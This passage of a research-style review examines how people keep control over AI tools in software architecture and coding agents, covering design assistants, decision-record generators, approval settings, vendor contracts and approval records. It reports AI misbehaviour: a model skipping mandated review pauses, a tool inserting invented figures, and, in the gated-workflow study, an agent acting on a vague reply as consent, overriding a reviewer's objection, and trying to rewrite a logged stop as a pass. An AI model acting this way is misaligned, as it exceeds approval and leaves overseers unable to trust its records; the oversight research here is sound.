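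People asked for bounds and observability more often when the question was about autonomy than when it was about improvement in general. Among the 90 who also named the one thing they would fix or add, 32% asked for bounds in answer to the autonomy question and 12% in answer to the improvement question. For observability, the figures were 28% and 14%. Part of the gap may exist because asking for a single improvement leaves less room for secondary wishes. People may also not think much about controls until they imagine handing over more work.

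For the payments split, the lead developer could bound the agent by letting it work only on a separate branch. The shop could observe the new service by tracking order times, double charges and refunds. It could keep the change reversible by sending 1% of orders through the new service while the old payment code still ran, but only until it deleted the old code.

### Criticality as a rule

Engineers must also judge how much attention each decision deserves, which these safeguards don't determine. The focus group run by van Heesch and colleagues based this judgment on criticality, which combines uncertainty with the cost of change. One participant would accept things without fully understanding them "if I can estimate that the blast radius is more or less [bounded]". For consequential decisions, participants wanted thorough checks and ran experiments.

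The table illustrates the rule with three decisions about payments, using invented ratings from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The group didn't say how to combine the two ratings, so the table shows two ways.

| Decision | Uncertainty | Cost of change | Multiplied | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move payments into a separate service | 4 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Store amounts of money as whole cents | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
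| Try a charge again five seconds after a lost reply | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The split is both uncertain and hard to change later. There is little doubt about storing money as whole cents, which is common practice and avoids rounding errors, but changing it later would mean converting every stored payment. The right retry delay is uncertain because nobody knows how late the card provider's replies can arrive, but an engineer can change it in minutes.

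If the shop multiplies the ratings, the second and third decisions look almost equally unimportant. If it uses the higher rating, storing cents deserves as much scrutiny as the split, which seems excessive. The two ratings are better kept separate because they call for different kinds of oversight. High uncertainty is a reason to explore alternatives or run an experiment, while a decision being hard to change is a reason for someone competent to check it before it takes effect, even if the check takes five minutes.

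The retry delay shows a more serious weakness in the definition, which counts the work of reversing a decision but leaves out the harm done in the meantime. If the first charge went through but the reply got lost, trying again may charge the customer twice. If the shop takes 2,000 orders a day and this happens to 1% of them, it will have charged 140 customers twice after a week in which nobody notices. Changing the delay still takes minutes, so its cost of change is still 1.

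The participants did care about that harm. One said they were more scared with "10 million users in a database", and "blast radius" also refers to damage. The 65% of agent users who wanted a check-in before critical changes presumably had similar worries. A third rating, for the damage a decision could do before anyone noticed, would bring the rule closer to what these engineers said.

Ratings also depend on who makes them and when. A well-written proposal can make a decision feel less uncertain without making it safer, so someone who has read only the AI's case for the split might rate it a 2. The split becomes much harder to undo within a year, so a rating from the first week goes out of date. Letting the AI rate its own proposals would save time, but the check would no longer be independent. A developer in the Microsoft survey objected to the same thing in testing: "you must not have a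 GenAI system to evaluate itself".

The rule can also weaken the judgement it depends on. Van Heesch and colleagues warn that people build up cognitive debt, a loss of understanding of their own system, when they accept AI's decisions without thinking them through, especially decisions that are plausible and seem to have limited consequences. The rule lets engineers accept those decisions most easily, but engineers need to understand the system to estimate what a change would affect and how hard it would be to undo. After a year of accepting small changes to the refund code without reading them, the lead developer would be worse at recognising a change that needed close review.

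### When limits drive engineers away from the tool

Choudhuri and colleagues leave open how strict the limits should be. Too few limits cause developers to lose control and stop trusting the tool, while too many lead them to "route around the systems entirely". The researchers expect the right level to depend on the context and how critical the task is, but they have no data on how often developers bypass a tool or why.

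If engineers bypass strict rules, the shop could end up with less oversight than it would have under looser ones. If its approved assistant can't read the tickets and asks for permission 30 times in an afternoon, a payments engineer with a deadline might paste the refund code into a personal chatbot account instead. The shop would then have no declared scope, no record of sources and no control over what data had left the company. Engineers who stay with the approved tool may also start approving its requests without reading them, which Van Heesch and colleagues call "fly-by approval" and compare to dismissing cookie banners.

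In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers were more willing to let AI decide without their approval when a task took more mental effort. The odds were 1.20 times as high for each standard deviation increase in demand, which would raise a 25% chance to about 29%. The effect is small, but developers rated system design the most demanding of all 20 tasks, so they may be tempted to stop checking the work they oversee most closely.

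The same paper recommends that approvals require real engagement and that developers be accountable for how they review a change as well as for its outcome. Both would make each approval take longer, so a team could adopt them only if it had fewer approvals to make. Wu and colleagues suggest letting low-risk actions proceed automatically, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether. One of their respondents wanted to decide what an agent could access, change or delete "without having to supervise every action". Limits that the shop sets once, such as no access to live payments, could replace many of the 30 interruptions and give the lead developer time to study the split.

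That still doesn't establish how many interruptions engineers will put up with. Researchers could give teams the same tool with different numbers of approval steps, then measure how carefully engineers read each request and how much work they move to other tools.

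## AI tools that draft, record and check architecture decisions

Researchers have built AI tools for most stages of an architecture decision, from collecting requirements to checking whether the code still follows the decision. These tools generally let a person decide what to accept, but they also make smaller choices that affect what the person can accept, such as which options to list and which remarks in a meeting count as decisions.

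### A design method with pauses

The process in *An LLM-assisted approach to designing software architectures using ADD*, by Cervantes, Kazman and Cai, has a pause for the architect after every step. It runs in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and the researchers tested it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. It works as follows:

1. The architect writes down what the system must do, its constraints and the quality attributes that matter, and ranks them. The model looks for inconsistencies and asks questions.
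2. The model drafts a map of the business concepts involved and a plan that divides the design into rounds, each with a goal.
3. In each round, the model picks a part of the system to work on, selects known patterns or products for it, and turns them into components.
4. The model records each decision with its reason and a discarded alternative, then assesses whether the round has met its goal.

The architect sets the priorities at the start and can overrule the model whenever it pauses. The model selects the patterns, a step that Cervantes and colleagues consider a particularly difficult part of the method. Formally, the model only prepares decisions, because nothing goes ahead until the architect confirms it.

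The model "frequently forgot to stop after each step and wait for review". The pause was only an instruction in the prompt, so the model could skip it. A newer model would probably follow the instruction more reliably, but a program that blocked the next step until the architect clicked a button would enforce the pause regardless of the model.

The researchers also wanted to know how good the model's designs were without much help, so they confirmed nearly everything it proposed. Two architects from the same company checked one of the resulting designs, for a system that sells event tickets, against eight requirements. One thought it met two fully, five partly and one not at all. The other thought it met three fully, four partly and one not at all.

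Both reviewers were satisfied with how the design handled payments, which the model had put into a separate service. The online shop is struggling with this same choice, but nobody in the study seems to have found it difficult. The researchers hadn't asked the model to analyse trade-offs, which they list as future work. The reviewers judged whether the design could process payments, not whether payments needed their own service.

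The model proposed adding a service mesh, an extra layer of software that manages traffic between services. When the researchers questioned its complexity, the model revised the design to use an improved version of a simpler component instead. Cervantes and colleagues warn that less experienced architects may accept such designs blindly.

Other tools involve people at different points. *Assistants, Not Architects* (2026) describes four arrangements for designing networked systems, from asking a model for the whole design at once to having experts drive the specification. It finds that the arrangement significantly affects the results. *Bridging Requirements and Architecture* (2026) presents MAAD, in which several AI agents turn requirements into an architecture. Practitioners liked its thorough recall of design knowledge but still wanted people to validate its work, noting that "architects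 often favor their own solutions over those generated by LLMs". That preference could lead a team to reject good AI designs as well as bad ones.

### From a meeting to a draft record

Teams often settle a design by talking about it, and then nobody writes it up. The tool in *GADR* starts from the transcript of such a meeting and produces draft ADRs. Its agents are separate steps that all use the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro:

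1. The tool detects the language of the transcript and translates it into English if necessary.
2. One agent, which the prompt tells to act as a senior software architect, lists the decisions it finds, with their reasons and the alternatives the team rejected.
3. A second agent criticises the list. It looks for entries that overlap, repeat a broader decision, are too small for their own record or have no effect on the architecture. It also looks for important choices that the first agent left out.
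4. The first agent revises the list in response. A counter limits how many times this can happen.
5. For each remaining decision, the tool searches a collection of other projects' ADRs and the web for relevant facts, then drafts the record.

The second agent can catch careless mistakes, but because both agents run on the same model, they may also share blind spots.

The researchers tested GADR on five real transcripts, four from student teams and one from senior researchers planning a health platform. Four senior architects listed 23 decisions in these meetings. GADR wrote 17 records, which covered about 18 of the 23. It left out or only indirectly mentioned some finer-grained decisions, such as how a gym platform would spread its load across servers. The 18 out of 23 is only a rough measure because the architects' list also had gaps. In two of the transcripts, GADR found decisions that the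 text supported but the architects had not listed.

Fifteen students also rated records from their own projects, giving 55 ratings in all. In 52 ratings they agreed with the decision, in 51 they found the record clear and complete, and in 51 they said it helped them remember what the team had decided. These results are encouraging, but the students already knew the projects, and a record can be clear and complete without being accurate.

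Some records contained figures that nobody had mentioned. One, for an online shooting game, included a requirement that the network support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users. GADR had taken those numbers from an unrelated project's ADR. Another included the figure "93% industry adoption", which appeared nowhere in the transcripts.

The researchers compared GADR with giving the same model the whole transcript in a single prompt, with or without examples. They ran each method three times on each transcript. GADR's lists of decisions varied less from run to run, and its records explained more but were longer and took more work to review.

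The project's stakeholders, not GADR, adopt decisions. They have to correct the drafts, confirm each decision's status and choose which records become official. But GADR first classifies whether the team made a decision, and it sometimes records tentative ideas as accepted decisions. If the shop's head of engineering says in a meeting that "we could always pull payments out", GADR might draft a record that begins "We will move payments into a separate service". The lead developer would have to remember how firmly people spoke to correct it. The researchers want future versions to display each decision's status so users can reclassify it before it enters the record.

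### Reasons written from a title

Gupta, Feitosa and Dhar (*Context Matters*, 2026) studied what a model needs to write an architecture decision record (ADR) like a person's. They gave the model a record's title, such as "Use Jest as the Testing Framework" (Jest is a JavaScript testing tool), and had it write the rest. In some runs they also supplied earlier ADRs from the same project.

Their data came from 750 open-source projects with more than 4,500 records in total. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-235B, GLM-4.6 and Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough for a company to run on its own machines. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both similarity scores compare the model's text with the human record and run from 0 to 1. Tokens are the pieces of text that models process, usually a little shorter than a word.

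| Earlier records supplied | Similarity in meaning (BERTScore) | Similarity in wording (BLEU) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.820 | 0.019 | 1,123 |
| First three | 0.840 | 0.075 | 637 |
| Three closest to the title in meaning | 0.844 | 0.085 | 674 |
| Last three | 0.844 | 0.087 | 680 |
| All | 0.842 | 0.076 | 710 |

The human records averaged 527 tokens, so without history the model wrote about twice as much as people did. History helped every model. Even Gemma, given all the earlier records, came closer to the human text in meaning (0.833) than Gemini did with none. Gupta and colleagues conclude that context matters more than model size, and recommend supplying the last three to five records. Searching for similar records seemed to help mainly with decisions that affect many parts of a system, though they based this on an informal look at some of the outputs.

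Short project histories weaken the comparison between recent records and the full history. The average project had only six ADRs, and many had four or fewer, so the last three were often most or all of the history.

The scores also measure how closely a model's text resembles what a person wrote, not how good it is. Some of the human records only linked to a wiki page for their reasons, so a model that wrote out a sensible explanation would lose points for it.

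In this study, the title usually contained the choice already, so the model only wrote it up. With a vaguer title, such as one about "migrating to a new language codebase", the model also had to choose the language. Either way, it had to supply reasons that nobody had given it. If the lead developer gave such a tool the title "Move payments into a separate service" and the shop's last three ADRs, it would write a convincing case about quicker releases, even if the real reason was that a director wanted the change after reading an article about it.

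Rudra Dhar and colleagues reversed the task in 2024 by giving models the context and asking for the decision. According to *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026), the best models produced relevant decisions but fell short of human performance. A tool built this way proposes the decision itself, though a person could still reject it.

### Checking the code against the record

After the lead developer accepts an ADR, the code can still diverge from it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* used 980 ADRs from 109 open-source projects to test whether language models can detect this.

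The first model, Marco-o1, split the records into 1,471 decisions, and the researchers kept the 1,317 they counted as accepted. For each decision, a search program retrieved the five most similar code snippets. Marco-o1 then judged whether the code complied with the decision, violated it or did not contain enough information to tell. Three other models received the same material and Marco-o1's answer, then gave their own. All four models were small, with about 8 to 15 billion parameters.

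Three researchers checked a sample of 305 decisions by hand. The table shows each model's overall accuracy and the share of each kind of case it identified.

| Model | Right overall | Compliant code | Violations | Code insufficient to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marco-o1 | 91% | 100% | 88% | 69% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90% | 98% | 92% | 67% |
| Mistral NeMo | 85% | 96% | 77% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 79% | 85% | 92% |

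Three of the four models had the most trouble identifying cases where the code couldn't settle the question. Llama readily put cases in that category, but only 58% of them belonged there. In 92 of the 305 cases, at least one model was wrong, and 42% of those cases involved infrastructure and deployment, such as how a team sets up its servers.

The models mostly agreed with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this is weak evidence that they were right, because three of them had received the first one's answer. A "violation" could also mean only that none of the five snippets showed the decision in use. If the shop's ADR says that only the payment service may read the payments database, and the accounting software breaks that rule in a sixth snippet, the model won't detect it.

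The study also counted decisions marked "proposed" or "work in progress" as accepted. If the shop ran such a checker while the split was still a proposal, the checker could report the existing payment code as violating a decision that nobody had made.

The researchers treat the models' answers as early warnings, not final decisions. Someone must still decide how to respond to a correct warning. When the accounting software reads the payments database directly, an engineer could remove the connection, or the team could replace the ADR with one that allows it. Replacing the ADR may be better if the original reason for the rule no longer applies, but a checker may lack the information to determine that.

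### How often research specifies the human's role

Two literature reviews from 2025 suggest that studies of AI for architecture usually involve people interacting with the model, but they give little detail about what those people do. *Generative AI for Software Architecture* (Esposito, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 46 sources, 37 of them peer-reviewed. It reports that 80% involved some human interaction with the model, 14% explicitly had none and 6% didn't specify. However, its own table gives the first figure as 39 of the 46, or 85%.

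"Human interaction" covers observing, validating and adding to a model's work, and one of the examples is a chat assistant that helps novice architects refine their decisions. An architect who chooses between three designs and one who types a follow-up question both count. The figure therefore doesn't show that nearly every study specifies the human's role, or how often a person made the decision.

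Esposito and colleagues also found that 43 of the 46 sources reported no architectural method for validating the AI's output. Of the other three, one used the trade-off review procedure by Kazman and colleagues, one used a related procedure and one used automated analysis of the code. If a study has a person "in the loop" but doesn't describe how anyone checked the design, readers can't tell whether that person could have caught a bad design.

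*Artificial Intelligence Support for Software Architecture Practice* (Bucaioni, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) reviews 51 peer-reviewed studies. It groups them by what the AI worked on, such as designing a system, analysing decisions or reconstructing an old architecture, rather than by what was left to the architect. The researchers compared the studies with problems practitioners had described in interviews, and found that the AI tools mostly gave one-off recommendations from fixed inputs. If a company's priorities changed after a tool had recommended splitting a system, someone would have to notice and run the tool again.

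In March 2026, Bucaioni and colleagues found a related gap in commercial tools. None of the widely used ones they examined, which included documentation software, coding assistants and monitoring services, continuously connected a team's decisions with its code and with how the system behaved in use. At the shop, one tool might hold the ADR on payments while another records slow orders, and a person would have to work out that the payments decision explains the slow orders.

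### Chief analyst and chief strategist

For future tools, Bucaioni and colleagues propose that AI act as "chief analyst" and the architect as "chief strategist". The AI would handle the "what" and the "how" by gathering evidence, assessing risks, simulating alternatives and analysing trade-offs, and the architect must be able to trace every recommendation to its data and reasoning. The architect would be responsible for the "why", and would weigh the analysis against business goals, the team's skills, the company's culture and its long-term plans. The architect could also question the AI's conclusions or change its priorities, for instance by telling it to put room for growth ahead of short-term savings.

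The proposal is part of a research plan and has not been tested. Bucaioni and colleagues acknowledge that existing approaches offer "little guidance on how architects and AI systems should concretely collaborate in practice". They leave this collaboration to the last phase of their plan, after researchers have built better data, measures and models. Van Heesch and colleagues point to the same lack of guidance and present their focus group as direct evidence from practitioners.

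The two roles are hard to separate in a trade-off analysis. Suppose the assistant scores two options for payments from 1 (poor) to 5 (good), again with invented figures.

| Option | Ease of change | Speed | Reliability | Total, all weighted equally | Total, ease of change counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate service | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Stricter boundary inside the existing program | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 18 |

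With equal weights, the shop should keep payments in the main program, but if ease of change counts three times as much, it should split them off. The weights express what the shop cares about, so the strategist should set them. If the assistant reports only a winner and a total, it has chosen the weights itself, even if they are equal. If it shows the scores and asks the lead developer for the weights, a person makes that judgement, although the assistant has still chosen the scores and the rows.

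### Influence through options and reasons

An AI that selects the options has therefore already shaped the choice. If it leaves out the stricter boundary, the lead developer can't arrive at it by any choice of weights. They could still think of it themselves, but a comparison that looks complete gives them little reason to try.

Jackson and colleagues watched pairs of professionals design software with a language model. Three pairs asked the model to make a design decision for them. One pair adopted React Native, a framework for building mobile apps, because the model recommended it. Only four pairs told the model about constraints and decisions from outside the conversation, so many of its suggestions were based on incomplete information. *Who Does What?* (2026), which classifies the roles that people give language models in decisions, warns that asking a model for a final answer makes it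 easier for people to defer to it.

Experienced architects may be harder to influence, since practitioners who tried MAAD said that architects prefer their own solutions. The risk is probably greatest in teams without an experienced architect. Those teams also have the most to gain from a tool that lists options they wouldn't have considered.

Someone who chooses among options prepared by others can still make the decision. Consultants and junior engineers have always prepared options for other people, and a head of engineering who sends back a proposal because it omits an obvious alternative is exercising judgement. But a consultant can explain which alternatives they dropped, and why, more reliably than an AI assistant can.

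A finished architecture decision record (ADR) looks the same whether the AI wrote the reasons before or after the decision. If the lead developer reads the AI's case for an option before deciding, it may change their mind. If the AI writes the case afterwards, it can't have influenced the decision, but it can mislead people who later ask why the decision was made.

Quasar, the tool in *Using LLMs to Evaluate Architecture Documents*, assesses documents that an architect has already written. Its developers would like to build plugins that comment while the architect is still drawing. Earlier comments take less work to act on, but the architect also sees them before settling on a view.

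The shop could limit this influence and still use the tools. The lead developer could write down the shop's priorities and at least one option before opening the assistant, and the ADR could then state who suggested each option. If refunds go wrong a year later, the head of engineering could at least see whether anyone had considered keeping payments in the main program before the assistant recommended moving them.

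## Approval steps in coding agents and what the contracts say

After the shop's lead developer decides to separate payments, a coding agent can do most of the work. How much control people keep depends on where the agent must stop for approval, and many of those stops are optional settings. The vendors' contracts generally leave the customer responsible for what the agent produces, however few stops the customer has turned on.

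### The payments change from task to deployment

The table shows how two coding agents handle the payments change. Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub and can start work when someone assigns it an issue. Claude Code usually runs in a developer's terminal or code editor. Its new sessions there now start in "auto mode", which asks for permission much less often. The entries come from GitHub's and Anthropic's documentation and from Farrag and Saber's comparison of the documented controls of four such tools.

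| Step | Copilot cloud agent | Claude Code, starting in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Give the task | Only someone with write access to the code can do this | The developer running the session does this |
| Approve a plan | A person may read the plan, but the agent doesn't wait | A person must approve the plan, but only after choosing plan mode |
| Edit the code | The agent edits one branch without asking | The agent edits files in the project folder without asking |
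| Open a pull request | The agent opens a draft | The agent can open one that matches the request |
| Run automated checks | A person must click a button to start them, unless the team has changed this setting | By default, the agent can't disable them |
| Review the change | GitHub advises a thorough check | Anthropic advises a review |
| Approve the change | Neither the agent nor the person who gave the task can do this | By default, the agent can't approve its own pull request |
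| Merge it | A person must do this | By default, the agent can't merge a pull request that no human has approved |
| Put it live | Named people must approve, if the team has set this up | By default, the agent can't do this unless a person allows it |

Structural mistakes are easiest to fix in the plan, because nobody has written code for the change yet. In plan mode, Claude Code reads the shop's code and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the code until the lead developer approves. The exception is a terminal session in which the developer has enabled the option to bypass permissions. The lead developer can send the plan back with comments or edit it in a text editor. If the plan moves refunds into the new service and the shop wants to keep them where they are, the lead developer can delete that step in seconds.

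But someone has to choose plan mode. If a payments engineer opens a new session and types "make payments easier to release", the agent can start splitting the program without showing anyone a plan. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews riskier actions in the person's place, but it doesn't review ordinary edits to files in the project folder, which make up most of the work of splitting off payments. Anthropic also says auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Many of the users Wu and colleagues surveyed wanted the agent to stop and ask when their instructions were ambiguous. One reason for the new default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, is that users approve 97% of permission prompts anyway.

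Copilot's strictest rule applies to repositories that require approvals. The approval of the person who requested the change doesn't count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, so a second person has to approve it. This stops a developer from using the agent to put through a change that no colleague has seen. It also means that if the lead developer assigns the split to Copilot, the approval will carry someone else's name, perhaps that of a payments engineer who checked the code but had no part in choosing the design.

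Claude Code's merge rule does not cover direct pushes. By default, auto mode lets the agent push changes to the main branch of the repository it is working in without opening a pull request. The shop can prevent this with branch protection, a GitHub setting that requires an approved pull request for every change to that branch.

### Compulsory checks and who performs them

Farrag and Saber collected 121 documents, 107 of them distinct, as they stood on 16 August 2026. The collection covers the documentation of Copilot cloud agent, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin, GitHub's own controls, and eighteen policy documents from seven providers. For each of the nine steps in the table above, they looked for five kinds of information, which they call dimensions of accountability:

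- authority, meaning who may act;
- execution, meaning who acted and under whose name;
- verification, meaning who has to check, and whether anything forces them to;
- consequence, meaning whether the contract makes the provider or the user responsible;
- record, meaning what evidence remains afterwards.

They first rated each check on a single scale, as required, advised or not mentioned. A Cursor product didn't fit, because it required a check but had an AI perform it. They therefore split verification into two questions, whether the tool refuses to continue until the check happens and whether a person performs it.

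| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Work stops until the check happens | A colleague must approve a pull request before it can merge | Cursor's agent approves low-risk changes, or automated tests must pass |
| Work can continue without it | The vendor advises someone to read the change | An AI reviewer comments on the change |

When a manager hears that "every change needs approval," the phrase could describe either cell in the top row. Even in the top-left cell, the tool may require very little. For instance, someone can click the button that starts Copilot's automated checks without having read the code.

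Farrag and Saber list eighteen mechanisms, of which fifteen can hold up the work. Customers can leave off, switch off or sometimes bypass thirteen of those fifteen. The vendors stated the default setting for only six. Farrag and Saber inferred that the other nine, which include required approvals on GitHub, are off by default, because the vendors give instructions for switching them on. The shop therefore can't assume that a newly installed agent needs anybody's approval to change how payments work.

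At the merge, the four tools take three positions:

- Copilot and Claude Code require a person, though in different ways. Copilot's cloud agent can't merge its own pull request. Claude Code's auto mode blocks the merge of a pull request that no human has approved until a person steps in.
- Cursor offers a product whose agent can approve a change itself if the risk is below a level that the customer has set.
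- Devin recommends human review but doesn't require it.

Even Copilot's rule is not absolute, because GitHub's desktop app has a separate option that lets an agent merge a pull request on a user's instruction once the repository's rules allow it.

The entry for Claude Code is new in the revised version of the study, from September 2026. Farrag and Saber had originally made eight claims that a vendor documented nothing on some point, and five were wrong. Saber, who joined after the first round of coding, read each vendor's full set of pages and refuted four, three about Claude Code's controls on approval, merging and deployment, and one about Devin's control on deployment. A later check refuted a fifth, using one of Cursor's pages. The other three claims survived, one with a large qualification. Cursor labels its agent's commits as coming from Cursor, but it doesn't document whether the agent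 or the person counts as their author.

That is a poor success rate for claims of absence, and Farrag and Saber suggest keeping it in mind when judging their other claims of this kind. Their classification of mechanisms was more reliable. An independent coder who hadn't seen their answers agreed with 23 of 25 decisions, and both disagreements concerned the same mechanism.

Vendors also change these controls quickly. In August, auto mode was not yet the default for companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, and now it is. On 1 September, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that Copilot's reviewing tool can submit approvals that count towards the number a repository requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. The shop could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages but not to its payment code.

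### When the product approves and the customer answers

Under clause 1.4 of Cursor's terms of service, as updated on 13 August 2026, users are "responsible for evaluating" the use of any suggestion and bear all the risks of using it. Cursor also offers a product that does some of this evaluating. According to Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval*, its agent can approve a low-risk pull request after considering the customer's criteria, policy files and risk settings, and findings from other AI reviewers.

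On an ordinary reading of the contract, customers can hand the evaluation to Cursor's agent and remain responsible for it, much as a company is responsible to its clients for a contractor's work. Farrag and Saber therefore don't call this a contradiction. They object that the approval looks the same whether a person or the agent judged the change, so nobody can use it to establish whether the customer did any evaluating.

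Cursor's agent won't approve a change if another AI reviewer has found a problem that needs human attention, and Cursor states that the product doesn't replace a full code review. An architecture decision might still get past these limits. If the payments split arrived as 30 small pull requests, the agent could approve each one as low risk without any person having approved the split. The shop would still be responsible for the split under clause 1.4, and whoever chose the risk setting months earlier could end up in a moral crumple zone, blamed for a change they never saw.

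### Rights and responsibility in the terms of service

Cursor's terms are typical in this respect. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared fourteen policy documents for nine AI coding tools as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers independently read the clauses on ownership, responsibility, data and automated use. The providers generally gave users the rights to the output and made them responsible for whether it was correct and legal.

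OpenAI assigns its rights in the output to users but requires them to evaluate the output's accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic also assigns its rights in the output, and states in capital letters in its terms that use is at the user's own risk. If an agent writes a shop's payment service and the service charges customers twice, the shop owns the faulty code and may have to refund the customers at its own expense.

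Replit and Cursor also require users to compensate them for certain claims, and Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to $100 or what the user has paid, whichever is greater. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over output, but not if they disabled or ignored its safety features. A company like the shop would probably be on commercial terms, which can differ from consumer terms, but Farrag and Saber found that Anthropic's commercial terms also leave customers to judge whether the output suits their purpose.

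Treude considers this arrangement coherent when a person closely supervises the tool, but "increasingly strained" as agents plan and carry out larger changes. A developer who accepts one suggested line can read it first. If an agent has moved payments into a separate service, the developer may be able to accept the result with one click, but checking it properly may take a week. Under the contracts, both cases count as use of the output, and the user is equally responsible for each. That responsibility assumes that users can check what they receive, so it becomes harder to meet as agents take on larger changes.

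Treude suggests tying responsibility to particular events, such as starting a task, approving a plan, making a change and merging it. Farrag and Saber took up this idea and found that the contracts don't tie responsibility to such events. Five of the nine steps (planning, opening a pull request, running checks, review and merging) do not appear in the eighteen policy documents. Words for the other four appear only in unrelated senses, such as the "assignment" of a licence.

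Farrag and Saber acknowledge a reasonable defence of such general contracts, which is that products change faster than lawyers can rewrite the terms. A clause about Copilot's approvals written in August would have been out of date on 1 September. But a clause wouldn't need to describe every setting. They propose that providers at least identify each mode in which their product approves or runs changes without confirmation, and state what the user must do in that mode.

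The explicit duty to check output also varies by customer. GitHub's terms for individual users require them to review, test and validate output before using it. Farrag and Saber found no such duty in three documents for volume-licence customers, the group most likely to run agents on a large scale, but didn't retrieve every document those three refer to. GitHub's *Application card* tells users of the cloud agent that they are responsible for reviewing and validating the agent's responses, but the card is product guidance, not a contract.

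These contracts divide responsibility only between the vendor and the shop. The shop still has to decide which of its staff is accountable for the payments split.

### A workflow with a gate after each stage

Some teams add approval steps of their own. In spec-driven development, developers and agents write a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before anyone writes code. Spec Kit and Kiro are two tools built around this idea. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied a version that they had designed for Claude Code. It has six stages:

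1. **Decision.** The agent interviews the user, one question at a time, and records a single decision with its rejected alternatives, its consequences and a sign that should prompt the team to reconsider. Abdo and Brom adapted this document from the architecture decision record.
2. **Specification.** The agent researches the work and finds a source for every technical claim.
3. **Plan.** The agent lists the files involved, the likely side effects and a way to verify each step.
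4. **Tasks.** The agent divides the plan into small tasks, each with a list of the files it may change.
5. **Execution.** A new agent carries out each task. After each block of tasks, a coordinating agent compares the project's files with an earlier inventory, and it should stop if anything has changed that no task declared.
6. **Archive.** The agent files the documents away and proposes lessons for future work.

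The user must approve the documents from the first four stages in words before the work continues. With this workflow, the lead developer would approve the payments split before seeing any design for the new service, and approve the design before an agent changed the code. An engineer who only approves a finished pull request has to judge the split, the design and the code at once.

A reviewing agent also checks each document against a fixed list of defects. Some of these defects are decisions made in the wrong place, such as a specification that settles something the user hasn't decided or a task that leaves a choice to the agent carrying it out. In the projects with surviving reports, the reviewing agent found at least one defect serious enough to block progress in the first version of 15 of 20 documents. Abdo and Brom didn't check how many of these findings were correct.

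The authors also didn't count what people changed at the gates, but their logs contain some examples. At the end of one project, they accepted three of the eight lessons the agent proposed and refused the rest. At the end of another, they approved every proposal at once. They kept changing their minds after the last gate. The workflow had no procedure for this, so the coordinating agents sometimes wrote amendments to the task list for the authors to approve and sometimes did what the authors asked without one.

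One approval step failed because an agent took a vague reply as consent. While revising a book, the coordinating agent asked the authors whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them. They replied about redoing "the changes related to the author, etc.", and the agent added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them, but the coordinating agent edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes without asking the authors, who later had the new figures removed. The same could happen to a lead developer who answers a question about refunds with "fine, carry on".

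Almost all the controls in this workflow were instructions to the same AI model they were supposed to restrain. The coordinating agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 file checks. Most of these changes came from file-syncing software or the authors' own requests, and the check stopped the work only four times. On another occasion, the coordinating agent logged a stop and then tried to rewrite the entry as a pass. The agents carrying out the tasks mostly kept to their declared files, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the controls were the reason.

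The study provides limited evidence about software architecture. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users. Five of the nine pieces of work were books, a research dossier or a paper, and only four of the nine reached the last stage. Claude Code both wrote and analysed the logs, and no second person checked its coding of them. The study can show how a gate can fail, but not whether gates lead to better designs.

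### What an approval record proves

When someone approves a pull request, GitHub records the account, the version of the code, the review's status and the time. If the records are intact, they prove that a person or program using that account approved that version.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows how little this can establish. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers. Agents there worked through the engineers' own GitHub accounts. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 changes into the main version of its product, not counting routine updates by a bot. Every change had passed the required tests and had been approved from an account other than the author's.

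For 71 of the 263 changes, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji had left the decision to the agent. People may have decided on many of the 71, but nobody can now establish which ones, because Manji kept no record and the approvals look identical on GitHub.

The record can also lose part of a decision that a person did make. One of Manji's engineers approved two pull requests on the condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. If the shop's lead developer approved the payments split "as long as refunds stay where they are until January", GitHub would record that as an unconditional approval. Manji recommends that reviewers formally request changes instead of putting conditions in an approval.

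The table applies these findings to questions that the head of engineering might ask when the refund problems appear.

| Question about the split | What the record can show | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved it? | The account and the time | Whether a person or an agent decided |
| What did they approve? | The exact version of the code | How much of it anyone had read |
| Had it passed its tests? | The result and the time of the test run | What the tests covered |
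| Why did they approve it? | Any comment they left | Their reasons, unless they wrote them down |
| Who merged it? | The account and the time | Whose instructions an agent was following |

Farrag and Saber cite a study of 717 pull requests by agents in which 33.1% of the rejected ones had no visible reason for the decision.

Farrag and Saber also warn that GitHub's audit log keeps review events for only 180 days and doesn't distinguish an approval from a comment. They conclude that after seven months, nobody could tell from the published record who had endorsed a change. That would be serious for the shop, since the refund trouble might take a year to appear. But the conclusion seems too strong, because the audit log isn't the only record. Manji retrieved each review's status from the pull requests themselves. Those records were at most three months old, so the study doesn't show how long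 they last, but a company investigating an old decision should check the pull requests as well as the log.

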